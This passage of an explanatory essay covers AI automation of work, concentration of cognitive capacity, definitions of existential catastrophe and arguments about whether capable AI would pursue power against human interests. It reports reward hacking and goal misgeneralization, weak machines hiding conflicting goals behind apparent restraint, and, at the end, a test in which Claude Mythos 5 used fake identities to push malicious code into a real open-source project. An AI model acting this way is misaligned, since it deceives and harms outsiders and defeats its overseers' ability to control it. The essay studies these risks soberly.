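The arithmetic so far assumes that machines can do anything a person does. Suppose instead that every project takes 100 hours of work, that machines can do only part of it, and that people must do the rest before the project is finished. The table uses the same illustrative starting point and six-month doubling, and assumes that people can move freely to whatever work remains.

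| | Machines can do 80 of the 100 hours | Machines can do 40 of the 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do half of all the work | after 31 months | never |
| Machines do everything they can | after 43 months | after 28 months |
| Total output at that point, compared with people alone | 5 times | 1.7 times |

In the first column, parity arrives on the same date as before, because people can leave some of the 80 hours to machines and do the rest themselves. The limit comes a year later, when all 3.6 billion people are working on the 20 hours that only they can do, and more machines would add nothing. In the second column, machines reach 40% of the work and stay there, even if their number doubles another twenty times. Any further increase in their share depends on how quickly they learn new tasks.

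The weak point of this calculation is that it assumes a fixed recipe of 100 hours. If human work becomes the scarce input, companies will redesign projects to need less of it, and customers may switch to things that machines can make alone. *GATE* (2025), a simulation published by Epoch AI, links growth in computing power to the automation of tasks and to investment in the economy, and lets users vary such assumptions.

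Human work can also grow. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo points out that automation usually creates new tasks for people, such as setting goals, monitoring machines and coordinating the machines' decisions. Some of this work is easy to overlook. When a restaurant replaces waiters with an ordering app, the app does part of their job and customers do the rest unpaid.

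Even if machines could do every task, coordinating their work might slow them down. The economist Phil Trammell argues, in a report that Epoch AI summarises, that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results. Faster thinking would help with work that is hard to divide. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. In total they would equal 50 million workers at human speed, but each copy could do a year of human-speed reasoning in about a week. Fifty slower workers could not match that if each step depended on the one before, because they could not work on the steps at the same time.

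### How much of the work machines can do now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best tests of whether machines can do whole jobs. It uses 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, across 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. It succeeds if at least two of three human evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

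In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Many failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupted files, an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and drawings of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported that the best score by July 2026 was 16.1%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of the improvement came from the test setup, in which a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, three times as much as its rivals. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but the score would have been 14.6% even if the model had failed all the remaining ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*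 (November 2026) then reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic reported a score of 41% for Fable 5.2, about sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier. This doesn't mean that machines can do 41% of all remote work, because the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. Mazeika and colleagues note that a machine with a perfect score might still do worse than people at these. The index can also understate how much work machines could take over, because an agent that fails a project may have done most of it well, leaving less for people who are willing to finish the job.

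Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models averaged 65% of the available marks. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Work that is about two-thirds right saves time only if somebody can find the errors.

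Actual use is further behind. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). The 53% includes people who use AI only to polish one email a month. Asking what work people have handed over to AI is a better measure. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor.

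AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. That does not mean it does most of the work, because engineers also have to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough.

### Two worlds with the same total

The total amount of cognitive capacity does not show who has it. Hernandez-Orallo considers this the central issue, and worries more about the variance of intelligence than its quantity because differences in cognitive power, real or faked, have become more and more important among social animals and in human civilisations.

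Hernández-Orallo is right that we learn little about the danger from the total quantity of cognitive capacity alone. Two worlds could each have a thousand minds and a total capacity of 10,000 units, yet differ in danger. In the level world, every mind has 10 units. In the steep world, one mind has 9,001 and the other 999 have one unit each. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 0 in the level world and 80,919 in the steep one. Anyone in the level world who wanted to command half of the total capacity would need 499 allies, while the strongest mind in the steep world already has 90% of it and needs none.

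But variance can also mislead. Suppose a third world has 500 people with one unit each and 500 machines with 19 each. The total is again 10,000, and the variance is only 81, about a thousandth of that in the steep world, although people have just 5% of the capacity. Machines that want different things may keep one another in check, but copies of one model may share its aims and faults and behave much like a single mind with 95% of the capacity. The variance depends on whether we count such copies as 500 minds or as one.

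The amount of capacity each mind has also matters. If every mind in the level world had enough capacity to design a plague, the variance would still be zero, but any one of the thousand could cause a disaster. These calculations also assume a common unit of capacity, which does not exist. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that human performance varies widely even though human brains are extremely similar. Machines differ far more than brains do in size and design, so their abilities might vary even more.

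Cognitive capacity has no standard unit, but computing power is a rough substitute, and it is only moderately concentrated today. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That share could rise quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years.

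### Capacity and control

Having most of the cognitive capacity is different from having control. A hospital board can dismiss a surgeon whose operations no board member could perform, and heads of government are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries. In the OECD chapter, Hernández-Orallo distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. A society might decide against automating most of a physician's tasks even if it becomes possible.

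The same chapter suggests how people could also keep the capacity. Someone who finds her way with a phone still chooses where to go, and Hernández-Orallo would count her as more capable with the phone than without it. On this view, a machine's work can count as the work of the person who directs it. It is hard to tell, though, when she has stopped directing the machine and, like the loan officer, is only approving what it does.

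People control a machine if they can give it instructions, notice when it departs from them, and stop it. Noticing departures gets harder as the amount of work grows. A person who reads at the pace of thought gets through about 4.8 million tokens in a working month, so it would take twelve people to read everything written by the AI worker that produces 57.6 million tokens a month. If machines did as much work as 3.6 billion people, there would not be enough people to read all their output.

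A hospital board oversees surgeons without watching every operation, by looking at how patients fare and asking other surgeons for their opinion. People can likewise judge machines by their results, but only where bad results show up in time to be corrected. They can also have machines check other machines, but then they rely on the checkers, and a checker built from the same model as the machine it checks may miss the same mistakes.

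## What counts as an existential catastrophe

If people lost control of their machines for ten years and then regained it, those years might be dreadful, but philosophers would not call them an *existential catastrophe*, because the damage would not be permanent. Bostrom (2002) similarly wrote in *Existential Risks* that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, but that the threat of one is not an existential risk because humanity could eventually recover.

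An existential *risk* is the possibility of an existential catastrophe. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so a future in which everybody survives can also be one. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* describes both distinctions as arguably obvious but often overlooked. Even a disaster that kills a billion people may not be an existential catastrophe.

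### The definitions word by word

Bostrom's 2002 definition covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) narrowed this to "premature" extinction and the loss of potential for "desirable" development. Bostrom counts it as a success if humanity achieves a good part of what it can and then dies out as the universe runs down. The word "desirable" makes the definition depend on a value judgement, since a civilisation could grow forever without becoming any better.

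Neither version mentions human beings. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean able to develop language, science, technology and a cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the boundary of our species matches what we have reason to value. It might be very desirable for people to change so much that they became another species, and permanently ruling out such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

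A ratiocentrist could accept this definition. A machine that does its own science is intelligent and comes from Earth. If we are willing to call it life, and it outlives the last human, then Earth-originating intelligent life has not gone extinct.

Bostrom's own examples from 2002 do not fit this reading well. He used *bang* to mean the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. One of his bangs is a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Because the superintelligence survives, the example fits better among his *shrieks*, in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what would be possible and desirable. He also listed flawed superintelligence there. The 2013 paper has a similar category, *flawed realization*, for a civilisation that reaches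 the height of technology in a way that permanently wastes most of its value. Under Bostrom's definition, then, machines that kill everyone cause an existential catastrophe only if what they do afterwards is worth little.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He uses "humanity" broadly. In a passage discussed in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, another forum post, he explains that he singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that "humanity" would include any new kinds of moral agents we create. Ord's test is close to what Kant meant by reason. A machine that was brilliant at science but did not respond to moral reasons would not belong to humanity in Ord's sense, though it would be intelligent life in Bostrom's (if it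 is alive at all).

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) requires sentience, the capacity to feel, as well as intelligence. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's *expected value*, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is on the evidence. A future in which humanity dies out at once and painlessly has a value of zero.

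Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 and a "large fraction" means more than half. (Greaves thinks either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold.) A dictatorship takes over the world, with a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it. If the future is worth nothing under the dictators and 100 without them, its expected value falls to 1, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Yet the best future that remains possible is as good as before. Greaves concludes that "potential" cannot mean the best possible future and that, properly understood, it amounts to expected value.

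She also distinguishes causing a loss from revealing one. If the dictators used AI to make their rule permanent and the public learned this only years later, the discovery would sharply lower everyone's estimate of how good the future will be, but it would not make the future any worse. Greaves therefore asks how things would go if an event happened, without treating the event as evidence about what had happened earlier, so the takeover counts as the catastrophe rather than its discovery.

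### Four test cases

These definitions agree about many disasters. They come apart in futures that contain capable machines, as four cases show:

1. Humans die out, and conscious, flourishing machines remain.
2. Humans die out, and the machines that remain feel nothing.
3. Humans live in comfort, but they have no say over the future and can never get it back.
4. A few thousand humans survive a collapse, with no thinking machines left and no prospect of recovery.

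A simpler definition is the end of our species. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the technology think tank IEET, maintains that people more often use the term this way.

| Is it an existential catastrophe? | End of our species | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conscious machines remain | Yes | No, if the machines count as life | No, if they are moral agents | No |
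| 2. Unfeeling machines remain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they create beings that feel |
| 3. Comfort with no say | No | Depends on what the machines do | Probably, unless the machines are moral agents | Depends on how much value is lost |
| 4. A few survivors, no recovery | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts come directly from the philosophers. Bostrom gives unconscious machines that replace humanity as an example of flawed realization, because the future would be wealthy but contain no conscious beings. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a forum post that uses Ord's categories, lists humanity's replacement by machines that cannot feel among its dystopias. Greaves adds the exception in her column, that unfeeling machines might create many other beings with good lives, in which case little value would be lost.

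An outside observer might not be able to tell the first case from the second, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Greaves's definition can handle this uncertainty, but the result is awkward because it depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100, and the machines' future is worth the same if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If the evidence gives a 40% chance that they are conscious, replacing humanity with them would cut expected value from 100 to 40. This 60% loss is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss, but not if it is 90%.

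The third case, in which people live comfortably but have no say, is the hardest to classify. Ord describes an "unrecoverable dystopia" as a civilisation locked into a terrible form, with little or no value, and a comfortable life is not obviously terrible. But he also ties humanity's potential to what people can achieve together, and people with no say cannot achieve much. If the machines are moral agents, though, they belong to "humanity" in Ord's sense, and their achievements count too.

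For Bostrom and Greaves, most of the value may lie far from the comfortable humans. Suppose life on Earth contributes 5 of the 100 units, and the machines' use of everything else could contribute the other 95. There is a catastrophe if the machines waste everything else but not if they use it well, even though the lives of the people on Earth are the same in both cases. An anthropocentrist will think this misses what went wrong, which is that people no longer govern themselves. Greaves leaves room for values other than welfare, so one could give self-government a large weight of its own, but her definition does not require it.

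The fourth verdict also depends on what the machines are like. If the same few thousand survivors lived beside a thriving civilisation of conscious machines, Greaves would have no reason to call the outcome an existential catastrophe, and neither would Bostrom if he counted the machines as life.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Even if the answer in the first row is "no", the machines may have killed eight billion people. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process by which humanity disappears, from *Being Extinct*, the state that follows. Some people may think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, while others may think the absence of all later generations is also bad, and perhaps much worse.

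Torres illustrates the disagreement with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the reverse, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might have a very long history. If only Going Extinct is bad, the badness rises with every death and levels off at the last one, whereas in Parfit's view it rises sharply at the last death.

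The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years, 62,500 times the present population. Someone who gave all those lives equal weight would value reducing the chance of extinction by one in 62,500 as highly as saving everyone now alive.

When machines cause the extinction, the two views disagree about what else we need to know to judge how bad it is. Someone who cares only about Going Extinct will ask how people died. For them, the first and second test cases are equally bad if people died in the same way in both, whatever the machines feel. And if people freely chose to have no more children and left the world to machines, there may be nothing bad about the extinction.

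If we count the future generations who would never be born, how bad an AI takeover would be depends almost entirely on what the machines feel. Machines with good lives might make up for most of the loss, but machines that feel nothing would make up for none of it. Whether the machines are conscious therefore matters more as we give more weight to the distant future.

The largest estimates of the future lives that extinction would prevent include minds running on computers. Bostrom estimates 10<sup>16</sup> future lives if a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. His estimate rises to 10<sup>52</sup> if minds can run on computers and spread through space. Anyone who relies on the larger estimate accepts that a mind in a computer can matter as much as one in a body, so they cannot consistently object to conscious successors merely because they are machines.

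Another reason to mind Being Extinct does not depend on the number of happy lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, particular cultural traditions and our hopes for our grandchildren. Machines could be happy and have no interest in any of this. They might take up parts of it, such as science, but they would not be anyone's grandchildren in the ordinary sense.

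Torres warns that people who say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things. Some want to preserve our species, while others would accept or welcome its replacement by machines.

### Sudden and slow catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects, from *accumulative* risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses.

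In a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. In this scenario, life might be normal until shortly before the end.

An accumulative catastrophe might look like a run of ordinary bad news. Fabricated videos make voters distrust every election result. Automated attacks keep shutting down hospitals and banks, and governments respond with surveillance that makes people trust them even less. Each problem seems manageable. Then a long power cut, which a more stable society would have survived, sets off failures in food supply, payments and policing that make one another worse, and civilisation never recovers. This would end in something like the fourth test case. A slow loss of human influence to machines is different because it could leave the economy booming and end in the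 third test case.

Kasirzadeh points out that Ord explicitly takes a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Greaves's definition has a similar difficulty. Suppose that 35 successive events each destroy 2% of the remaining expected value. Together they destroy just over half, but none comes near the threshold. If a power cut then destroys the rest, the power cut counts as the existential catastrophe, even though it did less than half the damage. We could treat the whole sequence as one long event, as historians do with the fall of Rome, but people living through it would struggle to tell that it had begun.

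The distinction affects which work counts as reducing existential risk. Researchers usually put disinformation, surveillance and job losses in a separate category of social or ethical risks. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the existential dangers of AI, said in 2023 that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were different from his and not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing some of these smaller harms would also reduce existential risk, because it would keep society strong enough to survive a shock.

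Her hypothesis also has to explain why nobody would ever rebuild after a collapse. Bostrom thinks one might expect even a completely collapsed civilisation to recover eventually, so a permanent collapse needs a particular cause. He suggests that we may already have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, though he adds that surviving records of our technology could make rebuilding easier. If nothing prevented recovery, accumulated AI harms could be the worst disaster in history and still not be existential.

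### What the future is for

Apart from extinction, all these definitions refer to potential or value, and people disagree about what would fulfil humanity's potential. If a peaceful world stayed slightly above today's level of technology for as long as the Earth remained habitable, its people might be healthy and content but never settle space or redesign their bodies. Many people would call this a success, but Bostrom classifies it as *permanent stagnation*, along with collapse without recovery, because humanity never gets close to the greatest technological power it could have had.

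Bostrom admits that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. Greaves's version makes this plainer, since nobody can estimate expected value without deciding what is valuable. She notes that it is controversial whether even premature extinction would be enormously bad. It is less clear that extinction would be so bad if morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway, or if preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Some philosophers think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without us.

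One reply is that we can oppose a machine that kills everyone without settling any of this. Extinction by violence is bad on nearly every moral view, because it would cause enormous suffering, cut short billions of lives and frustrate most of what people want. Bostrom adds that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everybody is presumably wrong too. Even someone who thought an empty world would be better could condemn killing people to bring it about.

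This reply is sound but limited. It applies to the first two test cases only if the machines killed people, not if humanity dwindled peacefully. It does not apply to the third case, where nobody is obviously harmed. It also does not support Parfit's claim that killing the last 1% is far worse than killing the first 99%. Those who treat preventing extinction as an overwhelming priority because of future generations still need a view about what the future is worth.

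Bostrom also offers a way to think about potential that doesn't assume any particular goal. Because we may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, he wants humanity to keep its options open and become better at choosing among them. On this view, the problem with the third case is that the comfortable humans may be happy with the course the machines have chosen, but can't change it if it turns out to be a mistake.

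But keeping every option open is not neutral either, because one option is to replace humanity with machines, and some people want to rule that out for good. Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe, while someone who wants our species to continue might see it as the best way to prevent one.

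## Whether highly intelligent machines would act against human interests

Machines could cause an existential catastrophe without anyone, human or machine, wanting one. The best-known argument that they might do so involves no hostility at all. It has three premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A highly intelligent machine could want almost anything. (This is the *orthogonality thesis*.)
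2. Power is useful for most goals. Machines that want very different things would nearly all do better if they survived, gathered resources and controlled events. (This is *instrumental convergence*.)
3. Training does not reliably give a machine the goals its makers intend.

If all three are true, a capable enough machine may acquire a goal that people do not share, and override them in pursuing it. It could do this without hostility, just as a farmer can drain a marsh without having anything against the frogs. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, found that nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the film plot in which machines turn on humanity, and see indifference as the danger instead.

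### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, but the idea goes back to Hume, who thought that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. The thesis concerns *final* goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, not *instrumental* goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) conclude in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a machine built to calculate digits of π will not realise that it ought to promote art or human happiness, however intelligent it becomes.

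Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that people could not control a superintelligence. But they deny that the two together imply a danger, because they think each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The claim about control is about *general* intelligence, meaning everything a human mind can do and more. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A chess program has only instrumental intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child has both kinds, and may decide to lose on purpose because the point is for them both to enjoy the game.

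Suppose we use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If the machine has general intelligence, it can reflect on its goals as people do, and we need a reason to think it would keep a monstrous one. If it has only instrumental intelligence, it may never consider anything beyond its task. Programs already play Go far better than any human and threaten nobody. A Go program would become dangerous only if it worked out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of this could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

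Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think this but would not act on it, because it can only compare goals by the standard of its present goal. A machine that wants paperclips, asked whether it should preserve ecosystems instead, would choose whichever leads to more paperclips. Moral statements would not change its behaviour either. If "bad" means "leads to fewer victories at Go", then it is false that killing everybody is bad, other things being equal, and greater intelligence makes the machine less likely to believe a false statement. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the machine may well agree that killing everybody is bad and still pursue its goal.

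In some situations, a machine can have reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts a new goal, and promises to make a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser accepts because this will result in more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) treats such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal in *every* environment. They do not refute the weak version, which holds that each combination is possible in *some* environment, and the argument that intelligent machines could be dangerous needs only the weak version.

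Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. Kant believed something close to this, so on his view a rational machine would know not to use people merely as means. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that all three are true. Even if they were, we might not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure, in which case a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram.

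Häggström answers the charge of ambiguity by arguing that a machine with broad enough instrumental intelligence could be dangerous, and that its ability to think about ethics would not by itself make it safe. But his reply assumes an agent with one stable final goal, and he concedes that this assumption makes part of his argument circular. People do not have one stable final goal, and a machine trained on human writing might also have several conflicting goals. Deciding which of them should give way closely resembles the reflection that Müller and Cannon describe. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that reflection would move a machine's goals towards one of a limited number of stable sets of goals. The task would then be to start the machine with goals close to a good set.

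The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that hostile AI is likely. This criticism is fair, because showing that AI could be hostile doesn't show how likely that is.

### Power as a means

The second premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to improve itself, act rationally, protect its goals from change, avoid fooling itself about its success, defend itself and acquire resources. He argued that these drives would arise without anyone programming them in. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

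A small example makes the idea precise. An agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, and the right door leads to a choice between B, C and D. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat all 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes as equally likely. A comes top in six of them, so the agent goes right in the other 18, or 75% of the time. If A is being switched off, and the agent could do 99 different things by staying on, it will prefer to stay on in 99% of the possible rankings, even though it has no desire to survive for its own sake.

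Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the left door has a power of 0.5 and the right door 0.75. Roughly, they showed that if one choice leads to a copy of everything another leads to, and more besides, then at least as many goals favour the first choice as favour the second. The goals counted here are all the ways of rearranging a given list of values among the outcomes.

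This theorem covers agents that choose perfectly in a world they fully understand. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to many imperfect agents, provided their decision-making can be pointed at different targets. But both results are based on counting possible goals, and don't account for which ones developers are likely to produce. If training gives a machine something close to the intended goal, it doesn't matter much what most other possible goals would have led it to do.

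In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would be biased towards keeping its desires, having more choices later, and leaving less to chance. He did not find a general bias towards self-improvement or gathering resources, and concluded that the biases he did find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

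The bias against leaving things to chance is the least obvious. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, have D for certain, or toss a coin between B and C, with random values as before. The coin toss is the best choice only 29% of the time, while each certain outcome is best about 35% of the time, because the coin toss is worth the average of two outcomes and an average is less likely to be the highest value. An attempt to take over the world would be a gamble, so this bias may discourage it, although an agent that had already succeeded would have less left to chance than any other agent.

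A bias toward seizing control also does not necessarily make it likely. If an agent has a thousand possible plans, and seizing control is fifty times as likely to be the best as any other single plan, it will still be the best less than 5% of the time. Defenders of the premise can reply that many of the other plans would involve seizing some control, so counting it as one plan in a thousand is misleading.

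Christian Tarsney takes a position between the two sides in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that they will, but that it often predicts little, because we cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly complete power.

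The agent's choice between the two doors depends heavily on its chance of success. Suppose that it has to fight to get through the right-hand door, and that defeat is the worst possible outcome for it, with a value of 0. If it is certain to win, it chooses that door 75% of the time. With a 50% chance of winning, it does so only 37.5% of the time. Weak machines therefore have reason to leave people in charge even if their goals conflict with ours, and we could easily mistake their restraint for good character.

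### A machine that rewards itself

Another objection is that a very intelligent machine would change its goal because that is easier than achieving it. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, gives the example of a program that gets 100 points for solving a sliding-block puzzle, minus one for each move. Solving the puzzle in two moves earns 98 points, but if the program can rewrite its own scoring rule, it can award itself infinitely many points without moving a tile. No further action can then raise its score, so it becomes inert.

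Menezes argues that a superintelligence would eventually make itself inert, because it would by definition find a way around any safeguard that a human could design. He thinks the danger lies in the period before it succeeds, so better safeguards would prolong it. He makes an exception for machines that evolve by reproducing and competing, because any that made themselves inert would die out and the survivors would care about persisting above all.

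The argument depends on which rule the program uses to judge the change. Under the old rule, rewriting the rule leaves the tiles out of order and wastes a move, so it earns −1 instead of 98. A program whose goal is to order the tiles will therefore leave the rule alone, which is the same point Häggström makes about paperclips. Only a program whose goal is the score itself will rewrite the rule. It is an open question whether trained machines would be more like the first program or the second.

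Some philosophers doubt that rational agents must protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) point out that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent is never failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may show that dropping a goal is not irrational, but it doesn't give a machine that wants paperclips any motive to stop wanting them.

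A machine that did cheat would not necessarily be harmless either. Menezes's conclusion that it would become completely inactive depends on letting the score be infinite. If the score has a finite maximum and the machine's goal is to stay there for as long as possible, it has a use for guards, spare parts and a reliable power supply, and a reason to stop anyone from resetting it.

### Getting the goals wrong

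Training can produce the wrong goal in two well-known ways. One is by rewarding the wrong thing. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, with points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players.

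Training can also go wrong when the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped over the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards during training, so the agent had not been taught to tell them apart.

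Both programs were simple, and neither understood what its makers wanted. Modern language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually explain what people would object to. This makes it more likely that training will produce roughly the right goals. But a machine can know what people want without being motivated to do it, and some of the evidence from 2026 suggests that this happens.

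### Too little intelligence

Hernández-Orallo would describe the boat and the coin as failures of intelligence. After attending a 2017 conference on AI safety, he listed the concerns he had heard there, including a system that takes a goal too literally, one that tampers with its own rewards or drugs people so that they look happy, and a robot cleaner that finds a gun nobody prepared it for. Parents face the same problems when they leave children alone at home. Because avoiding these problems takes intelligence, Hernández-Orallo called the "infraintelligence" of autonomous systems the real danger.

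Hernández-Orallo is surely right that many accidents happen because machines lack understanding. A more intelligent system controlling the boat might have understood the purpose of a race. But a machine can understand a goal without sharing it, so greater intelligence fixes only failures of understanding. It makes the remaining failures worse, because a machine that understands people but does not care about them will be better at outmaneuvering them. Hernández-Orallo did not deny this, and added that we would have to be wary of truly intelligent systems in the longer term if people granted them autonomy.

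If he is right about the nearer danger, AI systems' errors should be inconsistent rather than steadily directed at a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into *bias*, which stays the same across attempts, and *variance*, which changes from one attempt to the next. Arrows that all land to the left of a target show bias, while arrows scattered around it show variance. They called the share of error due to variance *incoherence*.

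The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of size was mixed, but in several experiments larger models were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI may more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal.

This is real evidence against the idea of a machine that directs everything towards one purpose, but the measure has limitations. If a failure either happens or doesn't, such as an attack on somebody's computer, and bias and variance are measured with squared error, then a model that attacks in a fraction *p* of its attempts has an incoherence of 1 − *p*. A model that attacks once in a hundred attempts is therefore 99% incoherent, even if it spends that one attempt working steadily towards its goal for days. Because incoherence is a share of total error, it can also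 rise while errors of both kinds become rarer.

### A test that reached real people

Something very like this happened in July 2026 during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

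In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer detected the attempt, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It had first tried permitted methods, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), and it continued after the reviewer's warning until it used up its token allowance.

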